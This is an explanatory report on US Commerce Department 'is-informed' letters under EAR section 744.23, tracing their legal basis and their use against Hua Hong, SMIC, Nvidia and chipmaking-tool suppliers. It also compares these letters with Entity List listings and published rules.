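# The 2026 Hua Hong chip-tool halt and the "is-informed" letters that imposed it

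## Export licenses, chip factories and the three ways to impose a new restriction

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department sent letters to several makers of chipmaking machines, halting some of their shipments to two factories of Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker. It published no rule. The public learned of the letters from a Reuters report, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The department declined to comment.

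Export-control lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter because the company that receives it "is informed" that it now needs a license for specified exports. Legally, the letter imposes a license requirement, meaning the company must get the government's permission before shipping, though news reports called it a halt or a ban.

### The rulebook and its reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues such letters. It is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. A dual-use item has both ordinary commercial uses and military or similarly dangerous ones. Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act is meant to restrict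 exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential.

ECRA leaves most of the detail to BIS, which sets it out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rulebook exporters consult. The EAR covers items, destinations, customers and uses. BIS can amend it faster than most agencies can amend their rules, because ECRA lets it issue a final rule without first seeking public comment. It did so in November 2026, for example, with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

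The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which contains the EAR's general prohibitions, lets a company export without a license unless the regulations require one. BIS must therefore act before an ordinary sale becomes unlawful. Much of the argument over is-informed letters is about what form that action should take and who should get to see it.

BIS can act only on items that are "subject to the EAR", meaning items within its legal reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* contains the definition. It takes in everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever in the world it now sits. An etching machine from a California plant therefore stays subject to the EAR after ten years in Malaysia. Foreign-made goods can come within reach too:

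- A foreign-made item counts if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content. For shipments to China the usual threshold is 25 percent of the item's value. For certain chipmaking machines there is no minimum at all, so that, unless an exclusion applies, a single US-origin chip inside the machine can be enough.
- Some foreign-made items count because a manufacturer used US technology, software or equipment to make them. Lawyers call the provisions that bring these items in "foreign direct product rules".

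An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Being subject to the EAR only means that BIS may require one, and some other provision has to impose the requirement.

In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker (a company that makes chipmaking machines), and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for shipping such machines without a license. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the companies moved assembly and testing of partly American-built machines to South Korea after the US government restricted one of their customers. Their compliance staff then treated the finished machines as foreign-made, using a test that customs lawyers apply to imports and that does not appear in the EAR, but BIS regarded the machines as American. The penalty was twice the value of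 the transactions, the most the statute allows.

### How a license requirement becomes a ban

To find out whether a shipment needs a license, an exporter answers the questions in *Part 732*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS): what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. For the item and the destination, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive items, against a chart of countries. The customer or the intended use can also trigger a license requirement, even when the list and chart do not. BIS calls a requirement based on the intended use an end-use control, and it can cover ordinary goods such as a pump or a spare part.

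A company that needs an export license can still make the sale if officials approve its application. In practice, the outcome depends on the review policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance. For factories in China that make advanced chips, the policy is a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials will normally refuse. BIS sets it out in section 744.23 of the EAR, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Officials instead judge an application case by case if, for instance, a foreign-made product that does the same job falls outside the requirement. Some lawyers cited by the Congressional Research Service describe review under a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" the export.

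A change BIS made in January 2026 illustrates how much depends on the review policy. Nvidia, the American chip designer, already needed a license to sell its H200 AI chip in China, and BIS had reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS kept the license requirement but switched to case-by-case review for chips that met certain conditions. Some lawyers saw the change as an opening to a market that had been closed.

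Delay can have much the same effect as refusal. A company is not allowed to ship while its application is pending, and Miller & Chevalier report that BIS took longer on average to process applications in 2025 and the first half of 2026 than before. A chip factory under construction needs its machines in a certain order and at roughly the right time. If BIS takes eight months to approve a license, the customer may well have bought from another supplier by then.

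### Why the machines matter

Hua Hong is a foundry, or contract chipmaker, that makes chips other companies design. Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia, own no large chip factories and depend on foundries. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, ranks Hua Hong second among China's foundries, behind Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

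The chips a foundry can offer depend on its process node, a generation of manufacturing technology that the industry labels in nanometers (28, 14, 7 and so on downward). The number used to correspond to a physical dimension on the chip. Today it is closer to a brand name, but a lower number still means smaller and more densely packed transistors. AI chips need very large numbers of transistors working at once within a limited area and power supply. A designer using an older node can still build an AI chip, but it needs more silicon and electricity for the same amount of computing. BIS treats logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, as "advanced-node" chips if they are made at roughly 16/14 nanometers or below.

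Moving to a lower node takes more and better machines. A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition tool lays down a very thin film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed. The factory repeats this cycle many times, with cleaning and other treatments in between, for hundreds of steps in total.

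Chipmaking requires deposition and etching as well as lithography, which gets most of the public attention. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. A factory can reach 7 nanometers with the previous generation of machines by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones, a technique called multi-patterning, but each extra pattern requires more deposition and etching. A chipmaker without the best lithography therefore depends more on its deposition and etching tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the American companies that Reuters's sources believed had received the April letters, are major suppliers of both.

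The third, KLA, specializes in inspection and measurement. Engineers use its inspection tools to find defects in time to correct the process that causes them. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip passes through 500 steps, and each step leaves it undamaged with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The share of chips that survive is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. Raising the probability for each step to 0.9999 would increase that share to about 95 percent. As patterns get finer, smaller flaws can ruin a chip.

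In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the equipment under its new controls as needed to produce advanced-node chips. The bureau was defending its own rules, but it is probably right about the machines as a class. A particular American machine is a bottleneck only if no adequate substitute exists, however, and Reuters reported that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones.

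BIS cares about individual factories because some of these machines serve both older and advanced production. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) calls such tools "node-agnostic". An etching machine on a 28-nanometer line, making chips for household appliances, may be the same model as one on a 7-nanometer line. Whether the sale is sensitive therefore depends on how the factory uses the machine, which an outsider may find hard to establish.

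Before April 2026, the EAR already had a general rule for exports to Chinese chip factories. Under section 744.23, an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its product will go into chip production at a Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. For chipmaking equipment on the Commerce Control List, an exporter also needs a license if it knows that the factory makes chips but does not know whether they are advanced. Under that section, a toolmaker may therefore ship such equipment without a license only if it has concluded that the factory does not make advanced-node chips. BIS can replace that conclusion with its own by sending the company an is-informed letter.

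### A letter, a listing or a rule

BIS has three main ways to restrict sales to a factory that exporters have been supplying freely. It can send one exporter a private letter requiring it to get a license for certain shipments to a certain customer. It can put the foreign customer on the Entity List, a published list of foreign parties whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone then needs a license to send that customer the items specified in its entry. Or BIS can change the EAR for everyone in the situation it describes by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

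A published rule can take effect immediately. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips came into force on the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The delay usually comes earlier, from drafting and negotiation inside the government. According to Reuters's account of the April letters, the appeal of such letters is that officials can quickly impose a requirement on specific companies without a long rule-writing process.

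In this example, two imaginary American toolmakers, Northside and Southside, make etching machines that would suit a factory in Shanghai equally well. Neither company currently needs a license to export them there.

BIS sends a letter to Northside, which must now get a license before it ships the machine. Southside, which has received no letter, may ship without a license if it has concluded that the factory makes no advanced chips. If Southside is unsure and the machine is on the Commerce Control List, it needs a license under section 744.23 even without a letter. Northside may still sell the same machine to a factory that the letter does not cover.

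Suppose BIS instead puts the company that owns the factory on the Entity List and specifies all items subject to the EAR. Northside and Southside would then both need a license to supply it. So would a dealer in Singapore with a second-hand Northside machine, because the machine is of US origin. But another Chinese chipmaker that isn't on the list could keep buying.

BIS could publish a rule requiring a license for every machine of this type going to any chip factory in China. The rule would bind both toolmakers and the dealer, and it would also cover the factory across the road. Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research institute, argued for something close to this in testimony to Congress. McGuire thinks measures against named companies cannot keep up with China's rapid factory building or complex corporate structures, and that only country-wide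 restrictions on all machines capable of advanced production would be reliable.

A Japanese competitor with an equivalent machine is outside all of these restrictions unless its machine is subject to the EAR, for example because it contains enough US content. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers. Some of that growth presumably came from Chinese chipmakers buying more equipment from all suppliers, so it should not all be counted as lost American sales. But it is what one would expect if buyers who cannot get the machine from Northside turn to another supplier.

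## The legal power behind the letter, from the early 1990s to the present text

BIS's power to send is-informed letters about chip factories is in paragraph (b) of section 744.23. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the chip and supercomputer controls that include this paragraph, but the clause is about thirty years older. Officials first used it against nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs.

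### Weapons programs and the first "is informed" rules

A list of controlled goods works only if officials can guess in advance what a weapons program will want to buy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Options for Enhancing Export Controls* (1994), written for Congress, uses the example of calutrons, which Iraq had built to enrich uranium. If a military research institute in another country orders parts that would suit a calutron, the supplier may well suspect what they are for. But if the parts are on no control list, the supplier may feel no obligation to refuse the order or tell its government.

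President George H. W. Bush's administration tried to close this gap with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of December 13, 1990. In a report to Congress, Bush described it as strengthening controls on goods, technology and other help that could spread chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Commerce Department issued two regulations and proposed a third on March 7, 1991. Lawyers call such controls "catch-all" because they can cover almost any item going to a weapons program.

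No company could apply for a license for everything it sells, so a catch-all control needs a trigger. The department required a license if an exporter knew that its product would go to such a program, or if the government had informed it of this. The first trigger makes companies pay attention to their customers. The second covers cases where the government has information, perhaps from intelligence, that an honest exporter could not be expected to have.

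Exporters complained about both. Their objection to the second was that officials had warned only some companies about a bad customer, so those companies lost the business while competitors that had not been warned kept selling to that customer. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that Commerce officials admitted this had sometimes happened and promised to do better. The National Association of Manufacturers drafted a bill that would have replaced both triggers with a single published list of every product, country and customer for which an exporter needed a license.

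The government had good reasons not to publish every name. Seeing its name on a public list can help a company work out how the government found out about it. A front company can close and reopen under another name. The suspicion may also be wrong, and publishing it would then harm an innocent business. A customer that disputes the suspicion may demand proof that the government cannot release. These reasons are strongest for small trading firms that exist to hide a buyer. They are weaker for a large chip factory, which cannot easily move or change its identity, though the evidence about what it makes may still come from a secret source.

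The Office of Technology Assessment also considered keeping only the "is informed" trigger. A company selling unlisted goods would then have been responsible only after the government had warned it. Germany, which had both triggers, seemed ready to accept this as the common European rule. The United States kept both triggers, and section 744.23 still has them.

### From nuclear plants to chip factories

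BIS has copied the clause from one control to the next in part 744 of the EAR, which deals with end uses and end-users. In 2001 the section on nuclear end uses included it as an additional prohibition on exporters "informed by BXA", the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002. By 2011 the same prohibition was also in a control on military end uses (BIS 2011). BIS (2011) also contains a parallel clause on the activities of "U.S. persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies. It let BIS require a license for a service or other work even if the person shipped nothing.

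BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* added controls on military-intelligence end uses. BIS used the "is-informed" clause in those controls, section 744.22(b), for a letter to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026. The chip and supercomputer version followed in October 2022, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) put section 744.23 into roughly its present form.

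The idea has spread beyond exports. *"Is-informed" notices*, part of BIS's rules on internet-connected vehicles, lets the bureau tell a carmaker or an importer of certain hardware that it needs a specific authorization.

The Entity List once used similar language. In the mid-2000s, BIS's *Title 15* introduced the list with the words "The public is hereby informed", followed by the restrictions on supplying the parties named in it. This gave everyone the kind of notice that an is-informed letter gives one company.

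Each copy of the clause covers only its own end uses, so BIS must base a letter on a concern that one of them lists. The nuclear clause requires a concern about nuclear activities, and section 744.23 requires one about supercomputers, advanced-node chips, certain advanced computing items, or the development and production of chipmaking equipment. Together, the clauses now cover a wide range of end uses.

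### The wording of section 744.23(b)

Under the current text of section 744.23(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform "persons" that they need a license for certain transactions. BIS amended section 744.23 in January 2026, when it relaxed the review policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but it did not change paragraph (b) (Federal Register, 2026).

Section 744.23(b) lets BIS inform companies one at a time "by specific notice" or amend the EAR in the Federal Register. It contains no test for choosing between them. The connected-vehicle rule gives slightly more guidance, providing for a Federal Register notice "for larger groups". If BIS wants to stop three toolmakers from supplying one factory, section 744.23(b) allows it to write to all three, write to one, or publish the requirement.

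**A specific export to a certain end-user.** The requirement can cover an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a single country. A toolmaker can therefore need permission to deliver a machine that is already in a warehouse in China. The words "a certain end-user" point to an identified customer. BIS describes the power more broadly in its general guidance, as applying to specific items going to specific "entities or destinations". A letter covering every customer in a country would fit that description better than it would fit the wording of section 744.23(b).

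A letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the Commerce Control List. The rule for factories whose technology an exporter cannot determine is narrower, covering only listed chipmaking equipment and certain other listed electronics-related items.

An **"unacceptable risk"** can be a risk that an item will be used in one of the listed activities or a risk of "diversion" to one, for example if a factory buys a machine for an older production line and later moves it to an advanced one. Section 744.23 does not define "unacceptable" or set a minimum probability. Presumably officials may weigh the harm as well as the likelihood, so a small chance of a large contribution to advanced chipmaking could be enough.

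An example shows how the last two elements work together. Northside, the imaginary toolmaker from earlier, wants to send an ordinary replacement hose to the factory in Shanghai. The hose isn't on any control list. After an honest inquiry, Northside thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the factory makes advanced-node chips. That is not a "high probability", so Northside lacks the knowledge that would trigger the general rule and may ship the hose without a license. BIS may agree with the estimate and still find the risk unacceptable. Once BIS has informed Northside, the hose needs a license.

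Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice, so a casual warning from a licensing officer would not be enough. The post is senior within BIS but several ranks below the Secretary of Commerce. Paragraph (b) requires no vote by other departments, whereas an End-User Review Committee makes Entity List decisions under separate procedures in BIS's *Control Policy*.

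BIS may give the notice orally but must follow it with a signed written notice within two working days. For example, an official could phone a toolmaker on Thursday about a machine due to ship that night and send the written notice on Monday. Paragraph (b) does not specify what happens if the written notice is late. A cautious company would probably hold the machine and ask BIS.

A company that has received no letter must still obey paragraph (a), so Southside, the competitor in the earlier example, cannot treat the lack of a letter from BIS as approval of its sale.

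### What kind of letter is it?

A company that gets a worrying letter from BIS first has to work out whether the letter imposes a license requirement at all. In guidance issued in July, BIS (2024) distinguished four kinds of private notice:

| Notice | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Certain foreign parties that are on no public list have dealt with customers or destinations of concern | Look for warning signs and resolve them before doing business with those parties |
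| Project Guardian request | BIS wants it to watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse the order, or at least suspend it, and contact a BIS field office |
| Red-flag letter | An existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before | Investigate, and resolve the concern before filling the order |
| Is-informed letter | Specified transactions now need a license | Apply for a license and wait for approval |

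In March 2024, BIS began sending one set of supplier lists, which named foreign companies that, according to commercial trade data, were diverting goods to Russia. The goods were on a list of 50 types of item that Russia wanted for its weapons programs.

The first three notices alert a company to a problem it may be able to resolve itself. After a red-flag letter, for instance, the company might obtain good evidence that its customer has stopped sending goods on illegally. It should keep records of what it checked and why it was satisfied, and it may then ship without a license if nothing else requires one. If it ships without resolving the concern, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor in any later penalty case. Cooperation with a Project Guardian request counts in a company's favor, even in an unrelated case.

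After receiving an is-informed letter, Northside can no longer decide for itself whether it needs a license. Even if its own engineers inspected every production line in the Shanghai factory and concluded that it makes only older chips, Northside would still need one. The engineers' findings might help its application.

### From receipt to a license decision

In an is-informed letter, BIS specifies which items or activities now need a license, what policy it will use to review applications, and how to apply. Section 744.23(b) provides no waiting period after the notice, so the company has to quickly find the affected orders for complete machines, spare parts, and software, and hold back anything the letter covers.

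When BIS publishes a new rule, it often allows shipments already in transit to continue for a limited time. Paragraph (b) contains no such allowance, so the recipient has to look for one in the letter or ask BIS. The recipient also has to check whether license exceptions, which are standing permissions to make certain exports without applying, are available. Paragraph (c) rules out nearly all of them for the general requirements in paragraph (a) but does not mention requirements imposed by notice under paragraph (b).

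The company applies through BIS's online system. The form is a small part of the work, taking about half an hour by BIS's estimate. The company also has to explain the transaction and its customer.

Under paragraph (d) of section 744.23, officials reviewing an application consider the level of the technology, the customer, the company's plans for complying with the rules, and "contract sanctity", which means giving some weight to commitments the parties made earlier. For a Chinese-owned factory in China, they start from a presumption of denial. They start from a presumption of approval if the end-user has its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries and no Chinese company holds a majority stake. A South Korean company's factory in China could therefore get a license for a machine that BIS would refuse to a Chinese-owned factory nearby.

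A toolmaker's best argument for supplying the Chinese-owned factory is probably the exception for items with an uncontrolled foreign equivalent. Under that exception, BIS reviews the application case by case, without a presumption of denial, though it may still refuse.

It is less clear which review policy applies if the letter and paragraph (d) differ. Paragraph (d) is not limited to applications under the general rule, so it would seem to cover applications that follow a letter too. Yet BIS says in its guidance that it will specify a review policy in every letter. The law firm Venable's *On Notice* (2024) says these policies range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial. Section 744.23 contains no rule for resolving a conflict. In practice, an applicant would have to take the letter's policy seriously, since the officials who wrote it also review the application.

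### Shipping anyway, or asking BIS to think again

Breaching an is-informed letter, like breaching any other license requirement, can lead to administrative penalties, criminal penalties or both. A fine can reach twice the value of the transactions, as the Applied Materials case showed. After a conviction for certain offenses, BIS can also deny a person the right to export for up to ten years and revoke existing licenses. BIS (2023) cited these powers in a case that followed a conviction for smuggling goods out of the United States. For a toolmaker with most of its customers abroad, losing the right to export could be worse than the fine.

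The letter also makes a violation easier to prove. Under the general rule, BIS has to establish that the company had knowledge of a restricted use. Under paragraph (b), BIS mainly has to show that the company received the notice and then made the shipment. It doesn't have to show that the factory made advanced chips, because the requirement is based on the risk of a restricted use.

A recipient that thinks BIS has made a mistake can apply for a license and include its evidence, or ask officials to narrow or withdraw the letter. If it is unsure whether the letter covers a particular shipment, it can request an advisory opinion under part 748 of the EAR. The opinion would clarify the letter's scope but would not by itself change it. Part 756 allows appeals of BIS's administrative actions to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, and this seems to include individual letters.

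Paragraph (b) itself sets no expiry date for letters and no procedure for withdrawing them, so a letter without its own expiry date remains in force until BIS acts. BIS does not have to publish the letter, hold a hearing before sending it, disclose the evidence behind it, or send the same letter to the recipient's competitors. It also does not have to tell the factory, so a Chinese chipmaker may learn of the restriction only when its supplier fails to deliver.

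Paragraph (b) does not order the recipient to keep the letter secret. A toolmaker might have good commercial reasons to tell its customer why a machine is late, or its investors why sales will fall. BIS could request confidentiality in the letter itself, but paragraph (b) does not specify whether the recipient would have to honor that request.

### Why ordinary administrative law offers little help

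Most federal agencies could not regulate this way so easily. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets general rules for how agencies make regulations and decide cases, and it lets people challenge the results in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821(a) of title 50, exempts BIS's work under ECRA's main export-control provisions from most of the act: section 551, sections 553 to 559, and sections 701 to 706.

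Those sections include three protections that would otherwise matter to a toolmaker:

- Section 553 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider comments, and wait before putting the final rule into effect.
- Sections 554 to 557 contain procedures for formal hearings, which apply when another statute calls for a decision on a hearing record.
- Sections 701 to 706 provide for judicial review. They include the familiar standard under which a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence.

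The exemption applies to published rules as well as private letters, and BIS relied on it for the January 2026 rule on the H200. If BIS replaced a letter with a published rule, a toolmaker would gain a public text that also bound its American competitors, but no general right to comment first.

Long before the current chip controls, Congress included an almost identical exemption for dual-use export controls in the older Export Administration Act. The exemption is reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. A National Academies study found that the act was the only major export-control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from that kind of judicial review. Letters are only one of the things the exemption protects.

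The exclusion has limits. It does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so members of the public can request an is-informed letter, though BIS may be able to withhold it under that act's exceptions, such as those for classified or confidential business information. A company can also argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but such claims are usually harder to win than an ordinary complaint that an agency reasoned badly.

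The text of ECRA supports an argument for more openness. In the January 2026 rule, BIS listed the functions that the statute authorizes, which include "apprising the public of changes in policy, regulations, and procedures". A critic could argue that a series of private letters amounts to a change in policy and that BIS should announce it. BIS could answer that each letter merely applies an existing regulation to a particular customer. That answer is fairly convincing for one letter about one suspicious buyer, but less so if BIS sends similar letters to most of an industry.

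The exemption also does not cover penalties. Before BIS can impose a civil fine under ECRA, it must give the accused company notice and a chance at a formal hearing. A toolmaker that ships despite a letter can therefore demand a hearing before it pays a fine, but ECRA gives no equivalent right to a toolmaker that obeys the letter and loses the sale.

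## 2020 to 2022: letters that were followed by listings and rules

### September 2020: the letters to SMIC's suppliers

On September 25, 2020, BIS told some suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, by letter that they now needed licenses for certain exports to it. The stated reason, quoted in Caixin's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020), was "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use". Section 744.23 of the EAR did not exist yet, and BIS relied on section 744.21, the control on military end uses.

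SMIC received no letter and heard about the restriction from journalists. Two days later, in its *Clarification Announcement* (2020), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange, SMIC could say only that a document "suspected" to come from BIS was circulating online. It also denied any relationship with the Chinese military. After a week of asking its suppliers, SMIC confirmed on October 4 in *Further Information on U.S. Export Restrictions* (2020) that BIS had written to some of them. It warned investors that American equipment, accessories and raw materials would arrive late or perhaps not at all, and that production might suffer materially, but it did not estimate the loss. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that up to half of SMIC's equipment came from the United States.

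It was less clear who had received the letters. A Reuters story carried by Fox Business, *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*, named Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials as companies that might now need licenses, but did not establish that any of them had received a letter. Reuters also found that the Commerce Department had reversed its position, having told companies that applied earlier in 2020 for "military end user" licenses to supply SMIC that they did not need them.

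According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2020), the letters about SMIC covered only the items in Supplement 2 to part 744, BIS's list for military end uses. The list includes most consumer phones and laptops, because they contain encryption. BIS reviewed license applications for listed items with a presumption of denial. A supplier could still ship SMIC American products that were not on the list.

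### December 2020: the Entity List

The Defense Department named SMIC a "Communist Chinese military company" on December 3, as Barnes Richardson's *SMIC Added to BIS Entity List* (2020) notes. On December 18, twelve weeks after the letters, BIS put SMIC and ten of its affiliates on the Entity List. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), officials cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military industry, and evidence that SMIC had dealings with "entities of concern" in the military sector.

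The listing applied to every exporter and all items subject to the EAR, a much broader scope than that of the letters. It also named SMIC's affiliates, so suppliers no longer had to work out which companies belonged to SMIC. BIS let shipments already in transit continue and held no comment period.

The listing was milder, though, in that BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometers and below, and promised to review everything else case by case. Hughes Hubbard notes that BIS did not specify which items these were. Read literally, the phrase excludes any tool that can also make chips at larger nodes. The firm expected BIS to treat SMIC somewhat as it had treated Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, by licensing most sales and refusing the sensitive ones.

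A supplier could not be sure that the stricter policy had lapsed. When more than one license requirement applies to a shipment to a listed company, BIS reviews the application under each requirement's policy. Still, a toolmaker probably had a better chance of getting a license to sell older-generation equipment to SMIC in January 2021 than in October 2020.

### 2022: three toolmakers and two chip designers

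The next set of letters went to American toolmakers. In late July 2022, Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, said on an earnings call that the government had notified the company of wider restrictions on shipments to Chinese factories operating below 14 nanometers. In September, Reuters reported that Lam, KLA and Applied Materials had received letters requiring licenses to ship chipmaking equipment to such factories. The threshold was stricter than the 10 nanometers in SMIC's listing. As Reuters described them, the letters also applied to a class of factories rather than a single customer, which made them more like a rule than the SMIC letters were.

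The letter to Nvidia is much better documented, because the company described it in a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The government informed it on August 26, Nvidia (2022) told investors, that it needed a license to export two data-center chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia: the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The requirement took effect immediately. It extended to:

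- systems containing either chip, such as Nvidia's own DGX computers
- any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips
- technology for supporting or developing the covered products.

The stated reason was again the risk of military use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the letter to section 744.21, which BIS had also used for SMIC, and said that BIS rarely sent such letters.

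Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of sales to China in its current quarter might need a license, nearly 7 percent of the revenue it later reported for the quarter. Its August 24 forecast, published two days before the letter, had included those sales, so the company evidently had not expected the restriction.

Nvidia also warned that the letter might put it at a disadvantage against competitors who were not under the same restrictions. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that the restriction also applied to AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor. AMD told Reuters that it could no longer ship its MI250 chip to China without a license, but that its less powerful MI100 was unaffected and it expected no material effect on its business. Nvidia may have had other rivals in mind, or it may not have known that AMD was restricted too, since the recipient of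 a private letter has no sure way of knowing who else has received one.

Together the two letters covered almost the whole market for these chips. Fubon Securities estimated that Nvidia had nearly 95 percent of sales and AMD had the rest, according to an article on the website of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. BIS could therefore achieve nearly the effect of a rule by writing to two companies, which it could not do with chipmaking tools because Japanese and Dutch companies also make them.

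BIS had to adjust Nvidia's restriction almost at once. Nvidia had warned that the requirement could delay the H100 and force the company to move some operations out of China. On September 1, the day after it disclosed the letter, Nvidia announced that the government had authorized the exports it needed to finish developing the chip. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) lists two further permissions, which allowed Nvidia to support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and to ship orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. BIS seems unlikely to have meant to delay an American company's next product. If officials had consulted Nvidia beforehand, they would probably have learned of the problem, but they would also have revealed the planned restriction.

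The loss turned out to be much smaller than $400 million. Nvidia reported in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the restricted sales. It also took a $702 million charge for excess inventory, which it attributed mainly to weaker data-center demand in China, but it did not separate the effect of export controls from the effect of a slow economy.

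The wording of the letter helps explain how Nvidia could find substitutes. A future chip needed a license only if it matched the A100 in both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, so a chip with the same processing power but slower connections would not need one. Nvidia later sold an "800 series" designed for China along these lines. The published rule that followed the letter had a similar two-part test, and BIS did not close the gap until October 2023.

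### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its chip and supercomputer rule six weeks after the letter to Nvidia and about ten weeks after Lam's disclosure. Reuters had reported in September that the Commerce Department intended to turn the letters into regulations. The rule did this and added much that, as far as the public knows, was in none of the letters.

| | Letters of 2022 | Rule of October 7, 2022 |
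|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Nvidia and AMD for chips; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for tools | Anyone supplying an item the rule covers |
| AI chips | Named products and future chips of similar performance | Any chip above published thresholds, and computers containing one |
| Foreign-made chips | No known provision for other companies' chips | Covered if made with specified US technology or equipment |
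| Chip factories in China | Chipmaking equipment for factories below 14 nanometers | Any item subject to the EAR, for factories making advanced logic or memory chips |
| Work by Americans | Nvidia's technology for its covered chips | Support for advanced chipmaking in China, even with goods outside the EAR |
| Goods in transit | No allowance in Nvidia's account of its letter | Could continue if exported before November 7 |

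The letters were broader than the rule in at least one way, since Nvidia's covered Russia as well as China, while the rule's new chip controls were aimed at China. Russia was already under separate restrictions, and Nvidia had stopped selling there directly.

Publication also gave companies definitions they could apply themselves. BIS defined a supercomputer, for example, as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and a room 65 feet by 64 with a ten-foot ceiling has that volume. An exporter that had never dealt with BIS could check a customer's plans against those numbers, which it would not have known to do when the restrictions were only in letters.

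BIS expected about 1,700 more license applications a year, around 1,600 for advanced chips and computers and only 50 for the newly listed chipmaking tools. It expected so few for tools partly because few companies make them, and partly because some exporters would see no point in applying when BIS was almost certain to refuse.

The rule dealt with the supply-chain problem more broadly than Nvidia's private permissions had. Until April 2023, a temporary general license let many foreign companies keep assembling, testing and distributing the restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere, without having to apply. BIS may have learned from its dealings with Nvidia that it needed such a license.

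In the same document BIS added section 744.23(b), its power to send new letters about chip factories.

### What the comment period produced

BIS cited an urgent need to counter China's actions and put its controls on chipmaking tools into effect on the day of publication, without waiting for comments. It set a comment deadline of December 12, which it later extended. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, submitted 17 pages of comments in January.

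The association's main procedural complaint was that BIS had not asked companies to comment on a draft of the rule. It thought their comments could have prevented many of the rule's unintended effects. It accepted that officials had consulted some technical advisers, but understood that they had done so in a hurry. The complaint is fair, and it applies even more strongly to the letters, on which nobody outside the government could comment.

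The association also asked BIS to publish a list of the Chinese factories that made advanced chips. A supplier of ordinary components may be several transactions away from a factory and have no practical way to find out what it makes. Two exporters might also investigate the same factory honestly and reach different conclusions, and the more cautious one would lose the sale. BIS had answered a similar request before by publishing a partial list of military end users for section 744.21.

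Other comments were narrower. The association asked, for instance, whether a separate building that makes photomasks, the patterned plates used in lithography, counts as a "semiconductor fabrication facility". A toolmaker with a private letter has to settle this kind of question with BIS on its own, and its competitors never see the answer.

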